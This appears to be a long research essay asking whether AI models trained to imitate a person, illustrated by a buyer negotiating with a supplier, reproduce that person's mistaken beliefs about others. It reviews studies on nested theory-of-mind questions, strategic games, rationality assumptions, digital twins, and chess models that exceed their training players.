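The answer format greatly affects some models' scores. When You and colleagues offered seven options, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the full-order narrative questions rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed at about 55%. Options can give hints and let a model rule out wrong answers. An AI that predicts whether Hana will accept or refuse an offer also chooses from a short list, so the open-ended scores may understate how well some models would predict her choice.

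People found the questions hard too. You et al. gave three stories each to 20 adults from a Chinese survey panel, who answered 33.3% of the full-order questions correctly, and about 9% at fourth and fifth order combined. But unlike the models, they could not refer back to the stories while answering, so the low scores partly measure memory. The pilot was also small, and its results were erratic, with accuracy rising from 31.7% at second order to 58.3% at third.

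If Hana can't keep four layers apart either, her offers won't depend on the fourth, and an imitator doesn't need to model it. If she reasons one to three steps ahead, as most people did in the guessing games, the imitator needs roughly two to four layers.

### Answers that fit a shorter chain

In the delivery story, a typical wrong answer would be Wednesday, which is what Hana thinks Tom thinks. It would be right if the question had left out Priya. You et al. looked for this mistake in two open-weight models, whose internal workings they could inspect. Of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers to fourth-order questions, 75% were correct for a shorter chain. For Qwen3-32B, the figure was 50%. He et al. had seen a sign of the same mistake in 2023. GPT-4 gave the same answer at fourth order as at first order 59.8% of the time, although the correct answers matched in only 22.2% of cases.

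When the chain had only two people, most wrong answers gave the second person's own belief. For example, a model asked what Hana thinks Tom thinks would answer with what Tom really thinks. If Hana wrongly believes that Tom is desperate for work, she would make a low offer, but an AI imitating her that confused the two beliefs would make a fair one. It would imitate her less accurately, though it might well get a better deal. However, the stories give the model everyone's point of view, while an AI trained on Hana's emails may have little idea what Tom really thinks.

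To find out where the wrong answers come from, You and colleagues blocked the models from using each paragraph of the story in turn and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They report the change in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm. A drop of 12 nats divides a probability by about 160,000.

Hiding the paragraph with the deciding event lowered the log-probability of a correct answer by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. Hiding a paragraph that mattered only for a shorter chain lowered it by 0.5 and 0.2. When the answer was wrong but matched the answer for a shorter chain, hiding the deciding paragraph made almost no difference. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, the paragraph that determined the shorter chain's answer had the largest effect. The models had apparently found the evidence for a simpler question and used it to answer the harder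 one.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model finds a character's belief. In the test stories, two characters, such as Bob and Carla, each fill an opaque container with a different drink. The researchers then ask the model what one of them believes a container holds. The main example, Llama-3-70B, seems to tag each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. It stores the tags for the character and the container at the word for the drink. When a question names Carla and her container, the model carries the matching tags to the end of the text, uses them to find the drink, and copies its name into the answer. The researchers call this a *lookback*.

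The researchers tested the idea by copying internal values from one run of the model into another. In one story the correct answer was coffee, the second drink. In the other it was tea, the first drink. When they copied values from the middle layers of the tea run into the coffee run, the model answered beer, the first drink in the coffee story. Beer was the wrong answer to both questions, but the model should give that answer if the copied values represent "the first drink" and don't yet specify which drink that is.

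If the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the model attaches another tag to that sentence and later uses the tag to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. The researchers found similar mechanisms in two other models, but studied only two-character stories with first-order questions, and only cases that the models answered correctly.

The lookback also suggests how errors on nested questions might arise. A model that answers by finding one relevant place in the text may not need a model of Hana that contains a model of Tom. If it finds the place that gives the answer for a shorter chain instead, it will make the mistake that You and colleagues observed. In Gemma and Qwen3, they found that information about each person in a third-order question mostly travels directly from that person's name to the end of the text, without passing through the other names. They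 caution that the models could still represent nested beliefs along the way.

### From beliefs to moves

An imitator has to identify Hana's belief about Tom and then use it to produce her offer. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested these two abilities separately on three fairly small open models. In one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. The gap was small or absent in another set of stories, so it may depend as much on the questions as on the models.

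Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found a similar split when models had to act for themselves. They had older models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. LLAMA-2 70B predicted that move with 96.8% accuracy. Yet with a win worth 1 point and a loss −1, it earned about one point per round less than the best possible player, which is no better than choosing at random. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have fallen short by only 0.05 points per round.

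Some newer models no longer have this problem, at least in simple games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in two such games. One was a 150-round inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participant played the employee and earned points by anticipating the employer, a program that tracked the participant's choices and accounted for how its own moves would change the participant's expectations.

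People averaged 0.545 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, which was not significantly different. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371, but its average rose to 0.556 when it had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all of them. Its average score per round rose by about 0.06 points with each additional level of reasoning by its opponent, while people's fell by about 0.03. Sohail and colleagues also used the players' choices to estimate how deeply each was reasoning. GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above its opponent, which is the best way to win. People showed this pattern clearly only against the level-0 program.

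The comparison favours GPT-5 in several ways. It was given a list of the last ten rounds before every move and had no time limit. People had no list, and in rock-paper-scissors they had three seconds to choose. Each copy of GPT-5 also played only one opponent, whereas people played all three in turn and had to adjust to each.

These results look much better than the HOPTOM scores, partly because GPT-5 could reason before each move. Extended thinking also tripled accuracy on HOPTOM's fourth-order questions. But the tasks also differ. In rock-paper-scissors, both players see every move, so a player can reason one level deeper by starting from the same history and taking one more step of the same kind. In the delivery story, each layer depends on a different event, and an error about when Priya hung up will make the answer wrong however many steps the model takes.

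In a game, the player also learns after every round whether its last guess was right, so it can find a winning pattern without representing anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues point out that accurate prediction doesn't require an explicit model of the other player's mind. Tom's replies correct Hana's guesses, as in a game, but what he thinks she knows may depend on who was on which call.

Neither You and colleagues nor Sohail and colleagues trained a model to imitate a particular person. The HOPTOM questions have correct answers that don't depend on what any real person would say, and the games reward scoring points. People in the rock-paper-scissors study did worse against the deeper opponents, so a model imitating them would have had to do worse too. GPT-5's higher score shows that it can predict an opponent, but not how well it could predict a person who is predicting an opponent.

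Players with similar scores can also play differently. In the inspection game, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, but it changed its choice from one round to the next 53% of the time, compared with 46% for people. People also differed from one another far more than copies of GPT-5 did, and an AI that is supposed to act like Hana would have to learn how she differs from other people.

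## Do language models repeat people's mistakes about other people?

An AI that learns to act like Hana repeats her mistakes about Tom only as far as it learns what they are. In the earlier example, Tom would accept a low offer with probability 0.7, but Hana believes 0.4. Suppose the AI acts as though she believes 0.5. Errors in estimates add up, even though the money they cost does not:

AI's estimate − truth = (Hana's estimate − truth) + (AI's estimate − Hana's estimate)

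Here that is −0.2 = −0.3 + 0.1. Hana's mistake about Tom contributes −0.3, and the AI's mistake about Hana cancels a third of it. This calculation requires the truth about Tom, Hana's belief about him, and the AI's estimate of her belief, but most studies measure only two of these.

### What people get wrong about each other

In guessing games, people tend to act as though the other players think less than they do. The central assumption of the *cognitive hierarchy* model (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) is that each player believes everyone else takes fewer steps of reasoning. Each player then chooses the best response to a mix of those lower levels. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. At most one player can take more steps than all the others, so most players must be wrong about the others.

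Some bad guesses, though, come from misunderstanding the game rather than misjudging other people. When only two people play and the target is two thirds of their average, the lower number always wins, so zero can't lose. Yet *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which only 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose zero. An AI that copied the rest would repeat their mistake about the game.

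Imagining another person's perspective doesn't reliably help people predict that person's thoughts, feelings or preferences. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments and found no consistent gain in accuracy when people were told to do this, though talking to the person did help. Hana would probably learn more by asking Tom how busy he is than by imagining herself in his office.

People also overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. In the standard test, from 1977, people read about a dilemma, such as whether to write a term paper alone or in a team of three. They pick an option and estimate how many other people would pick each one. Those who favour an option usually give it a higher estimate than those who don't. At least one group must be wrong, but the gap alone doesn't show which one or by how much. Some gap is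 reasonable, because your own choice is weak evidence of what people like you would do.

Language models show the effect too. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four such dilemmas to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two open models. Each model showed the effect in three of the four, usually more weakly than people do. The models mostly picked the same option every time when free to choose, so the researchers instead told them which option they had picked. The results show how a stated choice changes a model's estimate of public opinion, but not whether the estimate is accurate.

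The best-studied error, at least in models, concerns rationality. Jern and colleagues (2017) showed participants 47 choices that another person had made between groups of items, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. For example, passing up two other candies to get a particular candy suggests a stronger liking for it than passing up only one. The rankings closely matched the predictions of two theories in which people usually choose whatever is worth most to them, with a correlation of 0.98 for both (1 would be a perfect match).

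### Models that expect people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested whether language models make the same assumption. They began with 9,831 problems in which real people had chosen between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. A gamble's *expected value* is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A simple standard of rationality is to pick the gamble with the higher expected value.

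People often don't. The share of people who picked a gamble correlated only 0.48 with whether it had the higher expected value. The models reasoned step by step and then predicted what a participant would choose:

| Model | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
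| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen.

Comparing 0.94 with 0.48 somewhat exaggerates the difference. GPT-4o named one gamble per problem, while the human figure is the share of people who chose a gamble, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. If a majority always picked the better gamble, and majorities of every size were equally common, the correlation would still be only about 0.87. But this explains only a small part of the drop to 0.48.

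The models also predicted poorly without step-by-step reasoning, but in a different way. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with expected value. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these predictions, and the one that fit best was that the model sometimes weighed probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them.

These results compare the models' predictions with what people actually chose. They don't include what an ordinary person would have predicted, so they can't show that the models got their mistake from people.

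Liu and colleagues asked each model to compare the 47 choices from the experiment by Jern and colleagues two at a time, then ranked the choices by how often the model picked each one. When the items were candies and GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated 0.97 with people's ranking. So GPT-4o drew almost the same conclusions about other people's tastes as people did. Those conclusions couldn't be checked against the truth, because the study had no independent measure of how much the choosers liked each candy.

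### Did the models get this from people?

If an AI had learned to imitate people's beliefs about each other, it would produce results like these. People assume that others' choices are more rational than they are, and what they write about each other presumably reflects that. Liu and colleagues add that writers and editors remove mistakes before publication, so the books and articles a model learns from contain less muddle than real life. They also suggest that the people who rate a model's answers may reward answers that match what they expect of others rather than what others do.

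But a model could also assume that people are rational without having learned this from people's mistakes. It can work out the best choice by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, and may then predict that people will find it too. The effect of reasoning supports this explanation. GPT-4o's ranking of the candy choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's when it reasoned step by step first, but only 0.65 when it didn't. If the assumption were a habit learned from human writing, we would expect it to appear more in quick answers.

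Liu and colleagues also ran a version with electric shocks instead of candies, which gives better evidence for inheritance. People's rankings departed further from the rational theories in this version. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.74 with the best-fitting theory, and people's ranking correlated 0.93 with it. If GPT-4o and people had only that theory in common, their rankings would correlate at roughly 0.74 × 0.93 = 0.69, but they correlated at 0.87.

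So the model shared something with people that the theory doesn't capture. It may have learned a human shortcut from text, or the theory may leave out something that both people and the model were right to take into account. Liu and colleagues did not train any models, but a direct test would be to train two on text that differs only in what the writers believe about other people, and see whether the models' predictions differ in the same way.

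An AI can also make a typically human mistake because it has seen misleading evidence. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. Most went along with it in public. Afterwards the researchers asked the dissenters what share of the group privately opposed it. The average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. People make this mistake too, but the agents had just watched a discussion with little open dissent. Anyone who took that discussion at face value would have guessed too low, so the agents could have made the mistake without learning it from people.

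### Guessing games with newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Alekseenko and colleagues used somewhat newer ones to repeat the guessing games in which players try to name a fraction p of the average of all the players' numbers. Each model played 50 times as one of 18 players, against the kind of students who took part in Nagel's original experiment. The prompt told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, which is close to asking it to act as a student predicting other students.

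Dividing a choice by p gives a rough idea of the average that the player expected:

| Player | Choice at p = 1/2 | Expected average | Choice at p = 2/3 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.1 | 54 | 36.7 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41 | 22.0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 39 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 25 | 16.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 18 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

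The true averages were only 27 and 37. An exact imitator would have repeated the students' mistake, but none of the models did. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

That sometimes made the models more accurate about the students and sometimes less. When p was one half, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as though the average would be 25, which is nearly right, and GPT-4o kept about half of the students' error. When p was two thirds, GPT-4o came close to the truth and Claude guessed too low. Llama 4 Maverick was badly wrong in both games because it played as if almost everyone would reason all the way to zero.

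Alekseenko and colleagues also compared Llama models of different sizes. In the game with p at one half, the average choice was 49 for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, 28 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 21 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model almost matched the students' average of 27, and it came close in the other game as well. This match may only reflect a middling ability to reason about the game, rather than beliefs about other players inherited from people, because the larger model's average fell below the students'.

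The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Alekseenko and colleagues reworded the rules with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average choice at p = 2/3 rose from 22 to 34. It seemed to predict clever opponents with the original wording, and roughly what the students had predicted with the new wording. A model whose predictions about other people shift this much with the wording can match human errors by chance.

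People can be wrong about AI players as well. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, though both models in the study picked 50.

### Are models simply more rational than people?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general explanation for results like these. Teo collects 15 studies of language models in strategic games and finds that the models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people. The proposal is that

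person's move = rational move + δ

model's move = rational move

where δ is the effect of people's limited ability to work things out. A model has read the solutions to well-known games, so according to Teo it can produce the answer without the limited reasoning that leads people astray. If that's right, a model should inherit few of people's mistakes in textbook games.

The guessing games fit this theory fairly well, but one of Teo's own examples counts against it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so betrayal is the rational move for someone who cares only about their own payoff. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from the rational move than people were. Teo suggests four tests of the theory but has not run them.

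Recent models also respond to context in ways that a simple theory of rationality doesn't predict. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure or quality. Context shifts people's choices in the same direction. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

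However, the models seemed to reach the same result in a different way. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, a person buying a treat cares less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where the researchers could check this, only 26% of the combinations of a model and a type of prompt showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both.

Sun and colleagues measured what the models chose for themselves, not what they expected people to choose. Still, the result is a reason for caution about inferring that a model inherited its behaviour from people because it acts like them. An AI might order the same hinges as Hana for months, for different reasons, and then order different ones when prices change.

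Models can also match people's accuracy without learning about others as people do. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models predict the moves of players with motives such as greed or risk aversion. The best models were about as accurate as people. But people worked out what each player wanted and used that to predict the next moves, whereas the models did not improve over the rounds. Unlike people, the models also failed to apply what they had seen of a player to a different game.

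A model like this might predict Tom as well as Hana does in their first week of business. After a year, Hana would know that he hates to lose a customer and would expect him to give way on delivery dates as well as on price. The model would still predict him as it did in the first week, so it would make mistakes about Tom that Hana would not, even if its average accuracy was once similar to hers.

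### Imitating a group or one person

An AI can also pick up people's mistakes about the planner. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) tested whether a model speaking as a member of a social group sounds like the group's members or like outsiders describing them. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as showing that models given only a demographic label tend to sound like the outsiders.

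If Hana's employer merely told a model to act as a buyer, the model might act the way suppliers think buyers act. For instance, it might haggle over every cent because suppliers complain that buyers do. The mistake would have started with suppliers like Tom, but it would be an error in how the model copies Hana, not Tom.

A language model should predict a person better when it has more information about them. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the participants and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

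Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers averaged only 0.20. Peng and colleagues also measured how close the answers were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only demographic facts such as age and income, 0.734 for the model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the real person's.

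Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and neither did Centaur, the model psychologists trained on human choices. But these twins were given a person's answers in the prompt, while an AI Hana would be trained on her decisions. When Peng and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on the earlier survey, it didn't beat the best prompted twin.

Some of the twins' errors concerned other people. The twins were more likely than the participants to believe that people are fair and that most can be trusted. If Hana is suspicious of Tom, a more trusting twin might take his word that the price of steel has gone up, while she would ask to see an invoice. This copying error could cost her money or save her some, depending on how honest Tom is.

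The twins also gave more rational answers than the participants did, with one exception. People tend to stick with the default option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known published experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the published experiment. The same could be true of false consensus, which has been in textbooks for decades. A model that shows a famous human bias may have learned it from what psychologists wrote about it, and may not show it in a situation they never described.

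### Measuring truth, belief and copy together

A few studies measure all three parts of the calculation, but for groups rather than individuals. The clearest example is about climate change. In a survey of 125 countries, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight it, but people thought only 43% would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to predict how willing people in each country believe others are to give.

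Averaged across countries, people underestimated each other's willingness by 28.7 percentage points. These are the models' predictions when they had full information about each country, including how many people were really willing:

| Model | Predicted underestimate (points) | Average error per country (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 | 13.2 |
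| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 | 14.8 |

Claude reproduced about 95% of people's average mistake and Gemini about half of it. So at least some models can predict a widespread error about other people quite accurately, even when the prompt contains the truth. They may not need a detailed model of anyone's mind to do this, because a simple regression on the same kind of country data had an average error of 4.8 points, about the same as Claude's.

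Giving models the true figure did not always make their predictions more accurate. When Powdthavee and Geiger gave only a country's name, GPT-4o mini was off by 9.0 points on average. When they added the share of people who were really willing, its average error rose to 13.8 points and Gemini's rose from 13.0 to 14.9, while Claude's fell from 7.6 to 5.4. GPT-4o mini and Gemini apparently moved their predictions of what people believe too far towards the true figure. Models made a similar mistake in the story tests, where they often gave a person's real belief when asked what someone else thought it was.

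Kang and colleagues studied the mistakes Democrats and Republicans make about each other. They used surveys of how each party sees the other and how each thinks the other sees it. People tend to believe that the other party's views are more extreme than they are. The researchers then had models answer the same questions while playing fictional voters. Models that had only a short description of the voter did not reproduce the gaps between the two parties well. When the models had a long interview about the voter's life, the match with people's answers improved by up to 87%. Because the voters were invented, the study can't show whether a model reproduces a particular person's mistakes.

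The data for such a test already exist. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey on which Peng and colleagues built their twins. In the survey, 2,058 Americans gave their opinions on ten policies and estimated how much of the public supports each one. Their own opinions give a fair idea of true public support, because the sample roughly represents the country. Researchers can compare each participant's estimate with support in the sample, and the twin's estimate with the participant's. The participants also answered these questions again some weeks later, so researchers could separate a twin's mistakes from participants' ordinary changes of mind.

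Toubia and colleagues report only that both the people and the twins overestimated public support for their own side. This doesn't show that the twins repeated anyone's mistake, because many twins didn't take the same side as the person they modeled. For example, about 45% of the participants wanted more deportations of immigrants, but 74% of the twins were against them.

Suppose true support for more deportations is 45%, and a woman who wants them thinks it is 60%. Her twin opposes them and puts support at 30%. Both overestimate how many people agree with them, but her estimate of support is 15 points too high and the twin's is 15 points too low. The twin has therefore reversed her mistake, with a copying error of 30 points. No published study appears to have done this calculation for real individuals and their twins, or for an AI trained on one person's decisions.

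## Can an imitator know the third party better than the person it imitates?

An actor playing Hana can act out her misjudgment of Tom while knowing that his order book is full. An AI could do the same. Suppose it has read Tom's replies to a hundred other buyers and can tell from his wording when he is busy. If its training rewards it for making the offers Hana would make, it will still make her low offer, and anyone who sees only the offer will think the AI misjudged Tom too. Saying that the AI "knows" he is busy is again shorthand for saying that it contains this information and that a different question would elicit it.

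### Predicting a mistake and making one

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for this possibility in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues, against people who think otherwise, that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, each line of a web page might give a large number, then the two primes that multiply to make it. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to work out the primes from their product, which is far harder.

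He applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes doesn't have to be prone to them. If this person plays you on stage, the performance will include your mistakes, but it won't show how capable the actor is.

We learn more about Hana than about Tom from this argument. To predict her low offer, the AI must work out that she thinks Tom is desperate for orders, whether or not he is. But knowing the truth about Tom helps when the AI lacks the evidence Hana had. In an earlier example, Tom was equally likely to be busy or idle, and Hana could tell which from his voice 80% of the time. An AI that didn't hear the call would guess her impression correctly only half the time. If it knew from other evidence that Tom was busy, it would guess correctly 80% of the time.

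The training data may also include Tom's own words. Training a model to predict the whole correspondence penalizes it for mispredicting his replies, which directly pushes it towards an accurate model of him. Training that scores only the planner's responses, as Centaur's did, doesn't have this effect.

### Does a harder task make a better model?

Several readers objected that you can infer little about how well a model does a task from the task's difficulty. Paul Christiano gave the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message and chooses at random still gets the unimpressive result of winning a third of the time.

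Another commenter divided a person's errors into random ones, which are almost impossible to predict, and systematic ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to repeat the process that produced it. If the AI predicts Hana's low offer by starting from her assumptions about Tom and reasoning as she does, it may contain no better model of him. I think this is the most important objection for nested models, because an AI could predict all of Hana's mistakes and still know no more about Tom than she does.

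A later review criticized Yudkowsky's post for showing that the *training task* is prediction but concluding, in its title, that the *models* are predictors and not imitators. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he only meant to refute the idea that imitating human text limits a model to human ability, and his main critic agreed that this idea is wrong. So training still rewards improvement after a model reaches Hana's level, but this doesn't show whether any particular model has passed it.

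The same reviewer said the question had become academic by 2024, since developers no longer train models on human text alone. The question is more practical for an AI version of Hana, because it would still learn her offers by imitation, whatever its earlier training had taught it about people like Tom.

Christiano agreed that these models are best seen as predictors and expected them eventually to become much smarter than people. He asked whether models before that point do their most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or get useful results by predicting what a human would say.

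Christiano suggested comparing two ways for a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. It can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps of human reasoning, which work for the model for the same reasons that they work for people. He thought each method would be better in some ways, because models pick up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack.

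The same comparison would work for Tom. Hana's employer could ask the AI directly how likely Tom is to accept, then have it write out Hana's thoughts before she makes her offer and take a second estimate from them. If the direct estimate is more accurate, the AI has information about Tom that it can use without Hana's reasoning. If the estimate from Hana's thoughts is more accurate, the AI depends on her way of thinking about him and probably shares her blind spots.

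### A story with two characters and an author

Stories written by a language model show that it can represent a person's false belief and the truth at once. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. One of their examples is a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

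According to Marks and colleagues, an AI continuing this story must model what Linda and David each believe and want, as well as the story's implied author. Linda is the planner and David is the third party. Her request makes sense only if she thinks of him as a friend, but his reply makes sense only if he is a rival. An AI that writes both parts well must therefore represent David more accurately than Linda does.

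It had an easier job than an AI imitating Hana would have, because the story states David's secret outright, while Tom is unlikely to mention in his emails that he is bluffing.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The character's author may have intended the mistake, may not know any better, or may have written the line for some other purpose, such as a coded message. An AI's low offer to a busy Tom is ambiguous in the same way. The AI may be portraying Hana's mistake or may share it, and we can't tell which from the offer alone.

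### The likeliest action can beat the planner

Whether an AI's better knowledge improves its offers depends on how it chooses among the actions it predicts. Suppose that each day the low offer is right if Tom is idle and the high offer is right if he is busy. Hana picks the right offer on 70% of days. The AI always knows which offer is right and exactly how likely Hana is to make each one.

The AI could *sample*, choosing each offer with the probability that Hana would make it, or it could always make the offer she is most likely to make. If her errors are random, she has a 70% chance of being right on any given day. The AI would then be right 70% of the time if it samples, and every time if it always makes her most likely offer.

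Now suppose that Hana is always wrong on the same 30% of days, because Tom is busy but cheerful on those days and she takes cheerfulness for a sign that he needs work. Her mistake is then the likeliest action, and both methods are right 70% of the time. A mixture of the two kinds of error falls in between:

| Hana's errors | Sampling | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| A 30% chance of error every day | 70% | 100% |
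| Always wrong on the same 30% of days | 70% | 70% |
| Always wrong on 20% of days, with a 12.5% chance of error on the rest | 70% | 80% |

The AI knows the right offer every day in all three rows. In the second row, though, neither way of choosing Hana's predicted actions reveals this, so someone would have to ask the AI what Tom will do instead of what Hana would do.

In the first row, taking the most likely action also matches Hana's actual choices more often than sampling does, on 70% of days compared with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. But it never makes a mistake, so it would be a poor way to simulate how often she does.

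The perfect score in the first row doesn't require any knowledge of Tom, either. An AI that sees the same signs as Hana and has learned how she usually responds would make the same offers. An imitator that does better than the person it imitates may simply be more consistent.

Most language models can also use a method between these two. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, makes each option's new probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is its original probability. At a temperature of 1, the AI samples from Hana's own probabilities and makes the right offer 70% of the time in the first row. At 0.5 this rises to about 84%, and at 0.1 to more than 99.9%.

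### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on chess. They trained three models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

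At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player they learned from. The third model did not exceed its limit of 1500.

The researchers also proved that ordinary sampling can't produce this result in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have supplied the example for any given situation. A model that learns the experts' combined behaviour perfectly and samples from it gets the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best score. At low temperature, the model in effect takes a vote among the experts and can beat all of them. It can even beat a single expert who usually makes the best choice but sometimes picks at random, as Hana does in the first row of the table.

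Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most blunders.

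The vote works only if the players' errors vary enough. To explain why the third model didn't improve, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the players' moves varied in common positions. Moves varied least in the data that included players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. That is plausible, but they compared only three models.

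For Hana and Tom, the main limitation is that the study measured how well the models played, not how well they predicted their opponents. A chess player has to anticipate replies, but the models could have gained all their strength from judging positions better. The researchers describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it doesn't show a model finding solutions beyond human experts.

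A more recent chess model leaves the question open. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800 and had it always play its most likely legal move. It reached a rating of 1837 against Stockfish, but that rating isn't directly comparable with the players' ratings. *CHSM8* also reports that Maia-3, the best current predictor of human moves, is 57.1% accurate. The moves Maia-3 misses aren't all mistakes by the player, since a position can have several good moves, but human play clearly contains a lot of variation that a low temperature could remove.

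An AI trained only on Hana can take a vote only among her own decisions, which removes the mistakes she makes on some days but not others. An AI trained on twenty buyers could also remove mistakes that only one of them makes. But if all twenty wrongly think that a cheerful supplier needs work, the vote will produce the same mistake.

### Errors that everyone shares

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, examined what happens when errors aren't independent. They invented a world of people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

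When the experts made different mistakes, a model trained on 100 of them, each with only 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The right answer can win the vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Similarly, the right price can be the most likely one even if only a fifth of buyers would offer it, as long as the rest disagree about what to offer.

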